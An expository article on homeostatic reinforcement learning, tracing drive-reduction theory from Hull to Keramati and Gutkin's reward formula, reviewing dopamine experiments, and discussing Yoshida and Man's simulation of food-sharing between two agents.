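# Homeostatic reinforcement learning and the coupling of agents' internal states

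## Homeostasis, set points and reinforcement learning

Homeostatic reinforcement learning is a theory of motivation and a method of training artificial agents. In this theory, an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the agent's bodily condition nearer to where it should be. This definition connects earlier research in physiology, on how a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar near the levels it needs, and in computer science, on how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed the theory for single animals, building on a shorter paper of 2011. More recent work applies it to pairs of agents, where the condition of one can count towards the reward of the other.

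In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) simulated a very simple pair of agents, which they described more fully about six months later in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). They based the simulation on an experiment by the primatologist Frans de Waal, who found that brown capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh will share food when only one of them can reach it. The two agents, the Possessor and the Partner, each have an energy level that is either High or Low. At every time step, a High level has a 10% chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until that agent gets food. Only the Possessor can reach the food. It can either EAT, which sets its own energy to High, or PASS, which sets the Partner's energy to High. The Partner has no actions. If either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row, the run ends and the environment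 resets.

A Partner that begins at High and never gets any food therefore lasts about twenty steps (ten on average before its energy drops, and ten more before the run ends). Keeping the Partner going sets the Possessor back slightly, because the Possessor does not eat on a step when it chooses PASS, and its own energy may drop on that step. Whether the Possessor ever passes depends on what its reward includes.

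### Homeostasis and set points

The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" in 1926 and defined it more fully three years later. He was extending an idea of Claude Bernard, who had argued in nineteenth-century France that birds and mammals can live independently of the weather because the fluids around their tissues stay nearly constant. In *Homeostasis*, Billman (2020) gives the current definition as a self-regulating process by which a living system stays stable while adjusting to changing conditions outside. Cannon also meant nearly constant, so he took the first half of his word from the Greek for "similar" rather than "same". As Bechtel and Bich (2024) point out in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, he described ranges. For example, he considered blood glucose between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre ordinary variation. Below 70, the body turns more of its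 stored glycogen back into glucose, and serious symptoms appear only at around 45.

The idea of a set point came from engineering. In the 1940s Norbert Wiener and the other founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, took negative feedback as their model of purposeful behaviour. The standard example is the household thermostat, which compares a thermometer's reading of the room temperature with a chosen temperature, called the set point. The difference between the two is the error, and the thermostat runs the heating or cooling until the error is gone. Physiologists adopted almost every part of this scheme, and *A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015) recommends a version of it for teaching undergraduates.

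Physiologists still disagree about whether bodies contain set points. Andrej Romanovsky, who studies body temperature, argues that the brain region once thought to compare the current temperature with a stored value does not do so, and that body temperature is instead a balance reached by several independent control loops. Others keep the term as a metaphor, since the body behaves as if it had a set point. Modell and colleagues concede that in most cases nobody knows which cells or molecules would produce the set-point signal, and that the supposed set point moves, as it does in a fever. The disagreement matters less for a simulated agent, whose set point is a number in the program, unless someone offers the program as a description of an animal. A set point is also not quite the same as one of Cannon's ranges, because an agent with a single set point benefits from correcting even a tiny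 departure from it, while nothing needs correcting within a range.

In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent's *internal state* is the set of values of the variables it has to regulate, such as its energy level. A variable's *set point* is the value at which there is no need, and its *deviation* is its distance from that value. The *drive* is a single number computed from all of an agent's deviations. It is zero when every variable is at its set point and grows as the deviations grow. The term comes from the psychologist Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory. Keramati and Gutkin picture the drive as the height of a landscape in which each location is a possible internal state and the lowest is the state with every variable at its set point. An animal short of both food and water is higher up the slope than one that is equally thirsty but well fed.

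High and Low are too coarse to show much of this, but Yoshida and Man also built a world in which energy is a continuous quantity with its set point at 0. There the Possessor loses 0.003 of energy per step and gains 0.1 from a meal, so one meal offsets the loss from about 33 steps. If it starts at 0 and goes 100 steps without food, its energy falls to −0.3 and its deviation is 0.3. A meal then reduces the deviation to 0.2. If the agent eats when its energy is already at 0, its energy rises to 0.1, creating a deviation of 0.1, because energy above the set point counts as a deviation just as energy below it does.

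Calling a homeostatic agent "hungry" is shorthand for the distance between two numbers, its internal state and its set point. Researchers who build these agents have warned against inferring that they have experiences. Robots already monitor their batteries, for example, and nobody concludes that a robot feels its battery run down.

### Why a fixed response is not enough

A thermostat works because someone decided in advance which device corrects which error. When it is cold, the thermostat switches on the furnace, which reliably warms the room. An animal low on energy has to learn where to find food, which may be across a river or may be gone from the tree where it was last week. Keramati and Gutkin identify the main gap in classical models of homeostasis as the lack of an account of how a simple corrective command, such as "go eat", becomes a workable strategy in a changing and uncertain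 world. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) extend this criticism to more sophisticated control theory, which can be used to find the best foraging pattern for a given environment but largely does not explain how an animal would learn that pattern.

A thermostat that can anticipate changes still differs from a living organism. Billman gives the example of a heating system that starts as soon as somebody opens a window in winter, before the room has cooled. Such a system needs a window sensor, which its installer must have thought to add. An organism learns such cues from experience, as when Billman's cat soon learns to tell a mouse from the neighbour's dog.

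Even the Possessor, which has only two actions, faces a simple version of this problem. Its program doesn't specify that EAT raises its energy, so it has to try both actions and register how its internal state changes. In the food-sharing experiment, Yoshida and Man trained it for 25,000 time steps to let it do this.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the theory of that kind of trying. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) model it as an exchange between an agent and its environment. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and selects an *action*. One step later it receives a single number, the *reward*, and enters a new state. For the Possessor, the state is its own energy level (and, in some versions of the experiment, the Partner's), and the actions are EAT and PASS.

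The rule by which an agent picks its actions is its *policy*. A policy may name one action for each state or assign a probability to every action. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the *return*, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the next step, r₂ the one after that, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each further step into the future. Yoshida and Man set it at 0.99, so a reward keeps about 90 per cent of its value if delayed by ten steps and about 37 per cent if delayed by a hundred. Their agents therefore have reason to accept a low reward now in return for higher rewards later. With γ at 0.5, a delay of ten steps would leave about a thousandth of the value, and rewards more than a few steps away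 would have little effect on an agent's choices.

Sutton and Barto count everything that an agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. By that rule, an animal's muscles, sense organs and energy level all belong to the environment. "Internal state" therefore means internal to the body, not to the part that learns and decides. The Possessor, for example, cannot raise its energy by deciding that it should be higher, and has to eat. Sutton and Barto also place the reward in the environment. A body may well compute its own rewards, but the reward defines the task, and an agent that could change the reward at will would no longer have a task.

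In standard reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward. A chess program gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a robot learning to escape a maze loses a point for every time step it spends inside. Sutton and Barto warn designers to reward only the outcome they want, because a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them and still lose the game.

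One of their examples is close to homeostasis but isn't a case of it. A robot collects empty cans in an office and runs on a battery whose charge is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring it one, or go back to recharge. It gets +1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. The robot has to regulate its charge, but in the theory the charge level is just one more fact about the situation, and the designer can set the penalty for a flat battery to any number. With a penalty of −0.1, the robot might collect more reward by continuing to search on a low charge and letting people rescue it than by recharging.

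### Where the reward comes from

The homeostatic version replaces these fixed rewards with a reward calculated from the drive. An agent's reward for a step is its drive before the step minus its drive after it, so the reward is positive when the drive falls and negative when it rises. Food therefore has no fixed value. In the continuous world, the Possessor earns a positive reward for the meal that took its deviation from 0.3 to 0.2, but a negative reward for the same meal eaten at the set point.

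*Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2023) proposes building artificial agents on the same principle. It separates the variables that describe the agent's own condition from those that describe the world, and derives the agent's primary reward from the first group. The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2026. The accompanying press release, AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, contrasts the approach with agents that learn from rewards "supplied by human designers". It also describes the team's three-dimensional test environment, which has predators and changing temperatures, and where an agent has to keep its satiation, hydration, body temperature and damage within viable ranges.

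The contrast is real but easy to overstate. Somebody chose those four variables and their viable ranges. The designer of a homeostatic agent gains by no longer having to assign a reward to every outcome, because the rewards follow from the agent's condition and change with it. But the designer still has to decide which variables the agent regulates, where their set points lie and how the deviations combine into a drive. In animals, natural selection made these decisions. Yoshida and Man hold that the parameters of such an agent are not arbitrary, because its viability depends on them. That is convincing for a monkey but less so for the Possessor, because Yoshida and Man also chose the rule that it dies after ten steps at Low.

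A drive defined this way includes nothing about other agents. The Partner can stay at Low for nine steps without affecting the Possessor's reward, and by Yoshida and Man's analysis, a Possessor that regulates only its own energy does best to choose EAT every time. A designer could encourage sharing by adding a bonus for each PASS, but that would again mean setting rewards for particular actions by hand. Yoshida and Man instead added the Partner's drive, multiplied by a weight, to the Possessor's own.

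What does an agent do once its partner's deviation counts along with its own? And what does a designer accept by making it count?

Several groups of researchers are interested in the answer for different reasons. For computational neuroscientists such as Keramati and Gutkin, the formalism is a hypothesis about how the hypothalamus, which monitors bodily needs, works together with the brain's reward circuits, and a version for two agents would extend it to social behaviour. Builders of artificial life and robots want agents that look after themselves without needing a separate reward for every situation, and would like to know what happens when several of them share a world. A third group, which includes Yoshida and Man, hopes for machines that care about people. Yoshida and Man argue that understanding the mechanisms behind empathy and modelling them in machines becomes more urgent as artificial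 systems grow more capable and more integrated into human society. In that application the partner would be a person, whose internal state is not available to the machine as a variable marked High or Low.

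## From Hull's drive-reduction theory to a formula for reward

The idea of rewarding an agent when its drive falls is much older than reinforcement learning. Hull published it in *Principles of Behavior* in 1943, and it dominated the study of motivation through the 1940s and 1950s. By the time Keramati and Gutkin revived it, most psychologists had given it up for reasons that are relevant to any agent rewarded this way.

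### Hull's theory

In Hull's theory, an animal has a need when its body departs from the conditions it requires to survive. Needs produce drive, which makes the animal active without directing what it does. A hungry rat in a box with a lever runs about, sniffs the corners and eventually leans on the lever, which releases a food pellet. Eating the pellet lowers the drive, and this reduction strengthens the connection between seeing the lever and pressing it. Hull called the strength of this connection *habit strength*. It grows with each rewarded press, by a smaller amount each time.

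Drive comes in a second time when the rat acts on what it has learned:

tendency to respond = drive × habit strength

Because drive and habit strength multiply, a well-trained rat that has just eaten hardly presses the lever, and a starving rat that has never learned what the lever does hardly presses it either. Hull's evidence came from experiments by Williams (1938) and Perin (1942). They trained hungry rats to press a lever, rewarding some only five times and others as many as ninety, then stopped the food and counted how often the rats went on pressing. Rats that had gone 22 hours without food pressed more than rats that had gone 3 hours, and the gap widened with training, as one would expect if drive multiplies habit strength rather than adding to it.

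Hull treated drive as a single quantity to which hunger, thirst and pain all contributed. Drive energised every habit the animal had, so a hungry rat should also be a little more eager to perform a habit that brings water. To explain why a thirsty rat nonetheless heads for water, Hull proposed that the animal learns to connect internal cues, such as a dry mouth, with particular actions. But he had no rule for combining temperature, blood sugar and water balance into one number. In practice, he and his followers mostly measured drive by hours without food or water.

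### The formula

Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), supplied such a rule. Let H be the internal state, a list of values h₁, h₂ and so on, and let h*₁, h*₂ and so on be their set points. The drive is

d(H) = ( |h*₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |h*₂ − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

To compute it, one raises each deviation to the power n, adds up the results and takes the m-th root of the sum. An outcome such as a meal changes the internal state by a list of amounts K, with one entry for each variable. A glass of milk, for instance, has entries for both energy and water. In this notation, the drive-reduction reward is

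r = d(H) − d(H + K)

With both exponents at 2, the drive is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the internal state and the set point. The 2014 article instead gives m = n = 1 as the Euclidean case, which is true only for an agent with a single variable. With several variables, the drive is then the sum of the deviations. Yoshida and colleagues return to m = n = 2 in their 2025 review, but they swap the letters, so that m is the power and n the root. Their condition, m > n > 1, is therefore the same as the 2014 article's n > m > 1.

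### Four properties of the reward

Keramati and Gutkin wanted exponents that would make the reward vary as animals' preferences do, and the condition n > m > 1 achieves this. An example is an agent that regulates only food and water, with n = 4 and m = 2.

| Food deviation | Water deviation | Food eaten | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
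| 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 2.9 |

Two units of food give more reward than one (8 against 5), and one unit gives more when the agent is hungrier (5 against 3). The same unit gives less if the agent is also thirsty (2.9 against 5), because the root flattens as the total deviation grows, and a large water deviation has already raised that total. The second unit adds less reward than the first, so the agent should show what economists call risk aversion, preferring one certain unit (worth 5) to a coin toss between two units and none (worth 4 on average).

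To check the general case, write x for the deviation that the outcome reduces, y for the deviation of some other variable, and R for the sum of all the other deviations after raising each to the power n. The drive is then (xⁿ + R)^(1/m), and its derivatives are

∂d/∂x = (n/m) · xⁿ⁻¹ · (xⁿ + R)^(1/m − 1)

∂²d/∂x² = (n/m) · xⁿ⁻² · (xⁿ + R)^(1/m − 2) · [(n/m − 1)xⁿ + (n − 1)R]

∂²d/∂x∂y = −(n²/m)(1 − 1/m) · xⁿ⁻¹ · yⁿ⁻¹ · (xⁿ + R)^(1/m − 2)

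The first is positive, so a larger portion lowers the drive further, as long as it doesn't exceed the deficit. The second is positive whenever n > m > 1, because both terms in the square brackets are positive. The drive therefore gets steeper as the deviation grows, and a fixed portion is more rewarding to a hungrier agent. The third is negative whenever m > 1, so an unrelated need lowers the reward. With m = 1, the needs would not interact. The copy of the 2014 article in the PubMed Central archive incorrectly prints this last inequality as "> 0", although the sentence beside it describes an inhibitory effect. The 2011 paper and the 2025 review give the correct sign.

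Risk aversion depends on how the reward curves as the portion k grows. This curvature is the negative of the drive's second derivative at x − k. It is negative whenever n > m > 1, so the fourth property needs no further condition. The condition printed in the 2011 paper, m > n > 2, fails for an agent with a single variable. With n = 3 and m = 4, for example, one unit of food is worth about 0.60 at a deviation of 3 and about 0.68 at a deviation of 2, so the hungrier agent would value it less.

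For the first two properties, Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which a rat must press a lever more times for each successive reward. Rats give up later when the rewards are bigger or the rats are hungrier. For the third, they cite findings that calcium deprivation reduces the appetite for phosphorus and that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. To test the fourth, they simulated an agent that could move between two compartments with the same average payoff but different levels of risk. The agent came to prefer the safer compartment.

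All of this applies to an agent below its set point. A portion larger than the deficit overshoots the set point, and in the worked case seven units of food at a deviation of 3 would give a reward of −7. The reward therefore rises with portion size until the portion exactly fills the deficit, then falls. In earlier models the reward rose without limit, because they multiplied the size of an outcome by the animal's deprivation, much as Hull multiplied habit by drive. Keramati and Gutkin showed that such a model is the linear approximation to theirs and is adequate for small portions.

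Yoshida and colleagues add that the formula makes agents averse to losses, in line with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. The agent does weigh losses more heavily: at a deviation of 3, gaining a unit brings a reward of 5, while losing one brings a penalty of 7. But prospect theory also predicts that people will gamble to avoid a sure loss, and this agent would not. It would accept a certain loss of one unit, with a penalty of 7, over a coin toss between losing two units and losing none, with an average penalty of 8. Keramati and Gutkin listed the different attitudes to risk in gains and losses among the things their formula did not yet explain.

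### Drive as surprise

The exponents are free parameters. In the reviews that the journal *eLife* published with the 2014 article, one reviewer objected that a theory cannot be said to describe optimal behaviour if its authors can adjust the quantity being optimised. He identified himself as the author of the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that organisms act to avoid states they would not expect to be in.

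The article's reply borrows from his own theory. Suppose that evolution has confined a species to certain internal states, and let p(H) be the probability of finding a member of the species in state H. Keramati and Gutkin propose that this probability falls off exponentially with the drive:

p(H) ∝ e^(−d(H))

The *surprise* of a state is −ln p(H), so it equals the drive plus a constant. The constant cancels when one drive is subtracted from another, so the reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new state's probability to the old state's. A reward of 5, as in the first row of the table, means the agent has moved to a state about 148 times as probable as the old one. For a single variable with n/m = 2, the distribution is a bell curve. A higher ratio flattens the top of the curve, so small departures from the set point barely raise the drive, and the formula comes closer to Cannon's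 ranges.

On this reading, the theorist no longer chooses m, n and the set points, since they describe the states in which a species has evolved to live. But Keramati and Gutkin do not estimate them this way for any species, so in practice the exponents are about as free as before. The reading also risks treating what is usual as good. Hunger would be unsurprising in a population that is usually hungry, so the probability has to refer to the states the species has evolved to occupy, not the states its members happen to be in. Yoshida and colleagues mention another interpretation, from *Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control* (Hulme, Morville and Gutkin, 2019). It ties the shape of the drive to an animal's chances of survival, which seems closer to the purpose of a set point.

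### Rewards that reduce no need

Hull's critics found several things that reward an animal without meeting a need. In 1950 Sheffield and Roby gave hungry rats saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy, and the rats learned a maze to get it. Two years later Miller and Kessen tested food without the taste. Their rats could turn left or right in a T-shaped maze, and one side led to milk, which some rats drank and others received through a tube into the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin cite this experiment to support their statement that food given by tube is sometimes not rewarding. But the tube-fed rats did learn to choose the side with milk, more slowly than the rats that drank it.

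Keramati and Gutkin answer both findings by separating what an outcome does from what the animal's senses predict it will do. Taste and smell supply an estimate of the outcome's effect, written K̂, and the animal computes its reward from the estimate:

r = d(H) − d(H + K̂)

The internal state still changes by the true amount, K. Saccharin has a positive K̂ and a K of zero, so it is rewarding but leaves the animal as hungry as before. Food delivered through a tube has a positive K and a K̂ of zero, so it reduces hunger without being rewarding. The estimate also explains how dopamine neurons can respond to food as soon as the animal tastes it, long before the food is digested. But a wrong estimate makes the reward wrong too, so Keramati and Gutkin's proof that seeking reward and staying near the set point are equivalent holds only while the estimate is correct on average.

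Keramati and Gutkin's main test case is an experiment that David McFarland published in 1969. Thirsty doves learned to peck a green key for water. McFarland then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which gave some birds water to drink and sent the same amount into the stomachs of others through a fistula, a surgical opening. The drinking birds switched to the yellow key, then pecked more slowly as their thirst faded, but the fistula birds never switched. Yet water satisfied thirst equally well by either route, since how soon the birds stopped pecking depended only on the total amount they had received. A simulated agent shows the same pattern, with K̂ governing its pecking and K its thirst. Keramati and Gutkin also use the simulation to predict that birds receiving half their water by each route should peck more slowly than birds that drink it all, and so take longer to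 reach the set point.

Keramati and Gutkin built part of this result into their simulation by setting K̂ to zero for the fistula. On the same assumption, Miller and Kessen's tube-fed rats should have learned nothing. The natural fix is to let the animal learn its estimate, as Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) did in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* by moving K̂ a small step towards the true effect K after every drink. Saccharin should then lose its appeal with enough experience, and Beeler and colleagues (2012) reported that taste without nutrition fails to keep food reinforcing.

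*Secondary reinforcers* were another standard objection. Money and a light that comes on before food meet no bodily need, yet people work for money and rats will press a lever to switch on the light. Reinforcement learning can explain this. When a pellet arrives unexpectedly after the light, the reward exceeds what the agent predicted, so the agent raises the value it assigns to the light. It then also learns actions that produce the light, because they lead to a state of higher value. Hull also held that cues for food become reinforcing, but his theory lacked a procedure for calculating how much value passes to the cue.

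Hull's theory had more difficulty explaining actions that animals take before any deficit exists, and that may even create one. Mansfield and Cunningham (1980) injected rats with ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature was large on the first day but had gradually disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day the rats got the cue but no ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

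Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that either starts a warming response when it notices the cue or does nothing. The ethanol arrives an hour later either way. Warming up first raises the agent's temperature above its set point, which reduces its reward at that moment, but makes the later fall in temperature much smaller. The total drive-reduction reward over 24 hours is higher with warming, so the agent learns to do it. If the ethanol then fails to arrive, the agent overheats, as the rats did. One reviewer objected that this merely reinvented *incentive salience*, Kent Berridge's theory that cues acquire a motivational pull of their own. Keramati and Gutkin replied that, in the mathematical version of Berridge's theory, an animal's present need multiplies the pull of a cue. A rat at normal temperature has no need for warmth when the cue appears, so that theory doesn't explain why it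 would start warming itself.

That reply is good, but the simulation is cruder than the rats' behavior. The agent can only warm up or not, and the smooth learning curve is an average over 500 agents. *Gradual proactive regulation of body state by reinforcement learning of homeostasis*, a preprint from October 2025, points out that existing models of this kind cannot adjust a response gradually from trial to trial or unlearn it as animals do. Its own model weights bad outcomes more heavily than good ones and adds a separate mechanism for suppressing the response. With these additions, the model reproduces both the gradual tolerance and the quick relearning after a break.

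The formula does less well with brain stimulation. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever hundreds of times an hour for a weak electric current to certain parts of the brain, which fed them nothing. The nearest thing to an answer in the 2014 article is a term that Keramati and Gutkin added after *eLife*'s editors had asked about obesity and drug-taking. For very palatable food they write

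r = d(H) − d(H + K) + T

where T is a bonus that does not depend on need. If the drive is the square of a single deviation, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), and a simulated agent with access to such food settles above its original set point and eats more. A large enough T with K at zero would describe Olds and Milner's rats. It would describe any other reward as well, so it marks the place where drive reduction has stopped explaining the behaviour.

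Exploration poses a similar problem. In a 1953 experiment by Robert Butler, monkeys solved discrimination problems when their only reward was a look out of a window. Yoshida and colleagues suggest adding a separate novelty reward to the drive-reduction reward, since an agent that explores will find more of the resources it needs. Rewards with no known set point remain a problem for any homeostatic account. Keramati and Gutkin concede this, and after the first round of reviews they withdrew a claim to have rescued Hull's theory.

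In a 2004 review, Berridge argues against drive reduction with evidence from electrodes in the hypothalamus. Stimulation through these electrodes can make a rat that has just eaten start eating again, as though it had become hungrier. Rats work to turn the electrodes on, although they should work to turn them off if a fall in drive is what rewards them. Berridge concludes that need mostly acts by making food and its cues more attractive, and that reducing the need is not itself the reward.

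He also has evidence that this change in attractiveness needs no new learning. In 2013 he and Mike Robinson taught rats that a metal lever signalled a squirt of intensely salty water into the mouth, and the rats learned to shrink from the lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that produce a craving for salt. When the rats next saw the lever, they approached and nibbled it, although they had never tasted salt while craving it.

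An agent that only stores a value for each cue could not do this, because its stored value for the lever would still be negative. Keramati and Gutkin anticipated this problem in 2011, distinguishing habits, which rely on stored values, from a system that predicts the outcome and recalculates the drive reduction for the current internal state. For habits, they suggested a rough correction that multiplies all stored values by the ratio of the new drive to the old. This works like Hull's general drive and has the same drawback of making a hungry animal keener on water. *Reward bases* proposes a third arrangement, in which the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward and weights these values by current need. The salt experiment therefore rules out one way of using the formula but not the formula itself, which is harder to reconcile with the electrode results.

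### Dopamine and internal state

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain's ventral tegmental area fire in bursts when an animal meets an unexpected reward or a cue for one. Researchers usually interpret the burst as a signal of *prediction error*, the amount by which a reward exceeds what the animal expected. If reward is drive reduction, the bursts should grow with the need that the reward would relieve, but not with other needs.

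Ted Hsu and colleagues (2020) recorded from this region in rats while a cue signaled water. Thirst, but not hunger, enlarged the response to the cue. A hormone that causes thirst also enlarged it in rats that had drunk enough, while a hormone that causes hunger had no effect.

In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) tested hunger and thirst in the same eleven mice. The mice learned that one tone meant food at one port and another tone meant water at a second. When they were thirsty, the dopamine response to the water tone peaked at 8.4 standardised units, against 4.4 for the food tone. When they were hungry, the response peaked at 7.6 for the food tone and 4.6 for the water tone. Most individual neurons responded to both tones, so the selectivity does not come from separate dopamine neurons for food and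 water. In mice that had eaten and drunk freely, artificially activating the hunger-promoting neurons of the hypothalamus more than doubled dopamine neurons' average response to the food tone but did not change their response to the water tone.

These results agree with the second property of the formula, that deprivation raises reward, and are evidence against a general drive like Hull's. They provide little evidence for or against the third property, that an unrelated need lowers reward. A mouse with no shortage of water gains almost nothing from drinking, so hunger can hardly lower that reward. A proper test would make mice thirsty and then make some of them hungry as well. *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner* (Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues, 2016) came closer to such a test. After rats had eaten their fill of food, their dopamine release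 fell for food and rose for a sugar solution. The formula predicts changes in these directions if food and sugar meet different needs, but that is doubtful because both supply energy.

Under the formula, reward also changes sign when an outcome moves the animal away from its set point. Ozawa, Nakagawa and Uchida (2025), in *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system*, studied this in mice short of either water or salt. According to AMED, Japan's agency for medical research, drinking water raised dopamine activity in the thirsty mice and salt water suppressed it, while the mice short of salt showed the reverse. A homeostatic reinforcement learning model produced the same pattern.

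Modellers have fitted the formula to data most closely for the need for salt. Duriez and colleagues adjusted six parameters of their agents, including the set point and learning rate, until the agents preferred sodium to potassium as strongly as salt-deprived rats do. The same agents then reproduced dopamine measurements that had not been used in the fitting, with responses to sodium that shrank as the deficit closed. They also treated lithium as equal to sodium, as inexperienced rats do, because the two taste alike and so begin with the same K̂. The agreement with the dopamine recordings is better evidence than the match to the rats' preference, because it is easy to fit six parameters to a single preference score.

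A newer result fits the formula less well. In *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) infused salt solutions into the mouths of salt-deprived rats. Dopamine responses dropped sharply just before the rats lost interest, and only once the rats had received enough sodium to replace what such deprivation usually removes. The timing fits a signal that tracks need, but the formula with n > m predicts a gradual decline, because each equal dose is worth a little less than the one before. Perhaps the brain's measure of its own sodium changes abruptly, or the drive changes more sharply than any power of the deviation.

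Tube feeding raised the question of whether the effects of food and drink inside the body can teach an animal anything. *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* (Grove, Gray and colleagues, 2022) gives a fairly direct answer. The researchers gave thirsty mice water for five minutes. About a fifth of the dopamine neurons responded while the mice licked. A second wave of activity spread through 39 per cent of the neurons about ten minutes after drinking began, when the bottle was gone. Water delivered straight into the stomach produced the same wave, but a salty drink that dehydrates the body did not.

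Grove and colleagues then gave mice two flavoured drinks. Each lick sent water into the stomach for one flavour and salt solution for the other. The mice came to prefer the flavour that went with water, so they had learned from rehydration alone which drink was better for them. They formed no preference when the experimenters let them drink for only ten minutes and then silenced their dopamine neurons. This is close to the learning rule of Duriez and colleagues, in which the true effect K corrects the estimate K̂, and it suggests how Miller and Kessen's tube-fed rats could have learned. But the second wave lasts about half an hour, and Keramati and Gutkin's model covers only brief bursts of dopamine.

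Other experiments activate the neurons that signal a need and test whether the animal tries to escape the signal, as Hull's theory requires. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* (2017) reports that mice act to end activity in thirst-promoting neurons. The findings for hunger conflict. Betley and colleagues (2015) found that mice avoid flavours and places that they associate with active hunger neurons. But *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* attributes the neurons' effect on feeding to food becoming more rewarding, which is closer to Berridge's view. Drive reduction may therefore describe thirst better than hunger, and a single formula for all needs would hide the difference.

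### Artificial agents

Engineers can use the formula without settling any of this. Yoshida and colleagues list a series of artificial agents built on it. The early ones chose among a few actions based on simple readings or images. Later ones control a whole simulated body and learn to move it because they have to reach food, even though movement itself isn't rewarded. Others operate in continuous time, and at least one has run on a physical robot. Dulberg and colleagues (2023) replaced the single learner working from one overall drive with a separate learner for each need, and let these learners compete over the next action. The divided agents coped better with complex environments, which is a reason to doubt that all of an agent's deviations should be combined into one number.

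## What an agent that maximises drive reduction does

It is not obvious that rewarding an agent for reducing its drive also rewards it for keeping the drive low. An agent that repeatedly let itself go hungry and then ate would receive a reward at every meal. Whether this is a good strategy depends on the return, the discounted sum of all the agent's rewards. For drive reduction, this sum simplifies to a form that shows which behaviour is best.

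### The return over an episode

Suppose that a run, or *episode*, lasts T steps. Let d₀ be the drive at the start, d₁ the drive after one step, and so on up to d_T at the end. With drive-reduction rewards,

return = (d₀ − d₁) + γ(d₁ − d₂) + γ²(d₂ − d₃) + … + γ^(T−1) (d_(T−1) − d_T)

Every drive except the first and the last appears twice: with a minus sign where one step ends, and with a plus sign where the next begins, by which time it has shrunk by a further factor of γ. The two terms for d₁ are −d₁ and +γd₁, which add up to −(1−γ)d₁. For d₂ they are −γd₂ and +γ²d₂, or −(1−γ)γd₂ together. Collecting all the terms gives

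return = d₀ − (1−γ) × Σ γ^(t−1) d_t − γ^(T−1) d_T

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T−1.

Two hypothetical agents both start at a drive of 4 and reach the set point within three steps. One begins to recover at once, while the other waits one step first.

| Drives | Rewards | Return with γ = 0.9 | Return without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 4, 4, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 3.42 | 4 |

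The identity gives a return of 4 − 0.1 × 2 = 3.8 for the prompt agent and 4 − 0.1 × (4 + 0.9 × 2) = 3.42 for the slow agent. Summing the discounted rewards directly gives the same figures.

The factors that multiply d₁ to d_T always add up to 1, so the return is the starting drive minus a weighted average of the later drives. In the three-step example the weights are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.81, so the last drive counts most. The last drive's weight shrinks as the episode gets longer. With γ at 0.99, it is 0.83 after 20 steps and 0.007 after 500.

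An agent that discounts future rewards loses by going hungry in order to eat. It gets a reward of −1 when its drive rises from 0 to 1, and +1 when the drive falls back to 0. With γ at 0.9, the second reward is worth only 0.9, so each cycle loses 0.1.

A drive is never negative, so no agent can collect a return larger than d₀. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, states both the identity and this bound for any policy, any episode length and any γ up to and including 1. Metoyer's agents have three needs, which all start at 0.5, and their drive is the sum of the squared needs, so they can earn at most 0.75 from relief. This limit also holds for the agents Metoyer later trained with a button that resets their needs, because a reset only moves the drive to another permissible value.

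But the terms cancel only if the agent computes each reward from its actual internal state rather than a wrong estimate K̂. Suppose an agent with a drive of 9 drinks saccharin and estimates that each sip lowers the drive to 4. Its drive actually stays at 9, so it gets a reward of 5 for every sip. With γ at 0.9, its discounted return from sipping forever is 50, while an accurate agent's return is at most 9. The bonus T for palatable food lets the return exceed this bound in the same way.

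### When seeking reward and staying stable coincide

Keramati and Gutkin prove that the path with the highest return is also the path with the smallest sum of discounted drives. Their proof uses the same rearrangement but covers only paths that end at the set point. The last drive is then zero, and what remains is

return = d₀ − (1−γ) × (sum of discounted drives)

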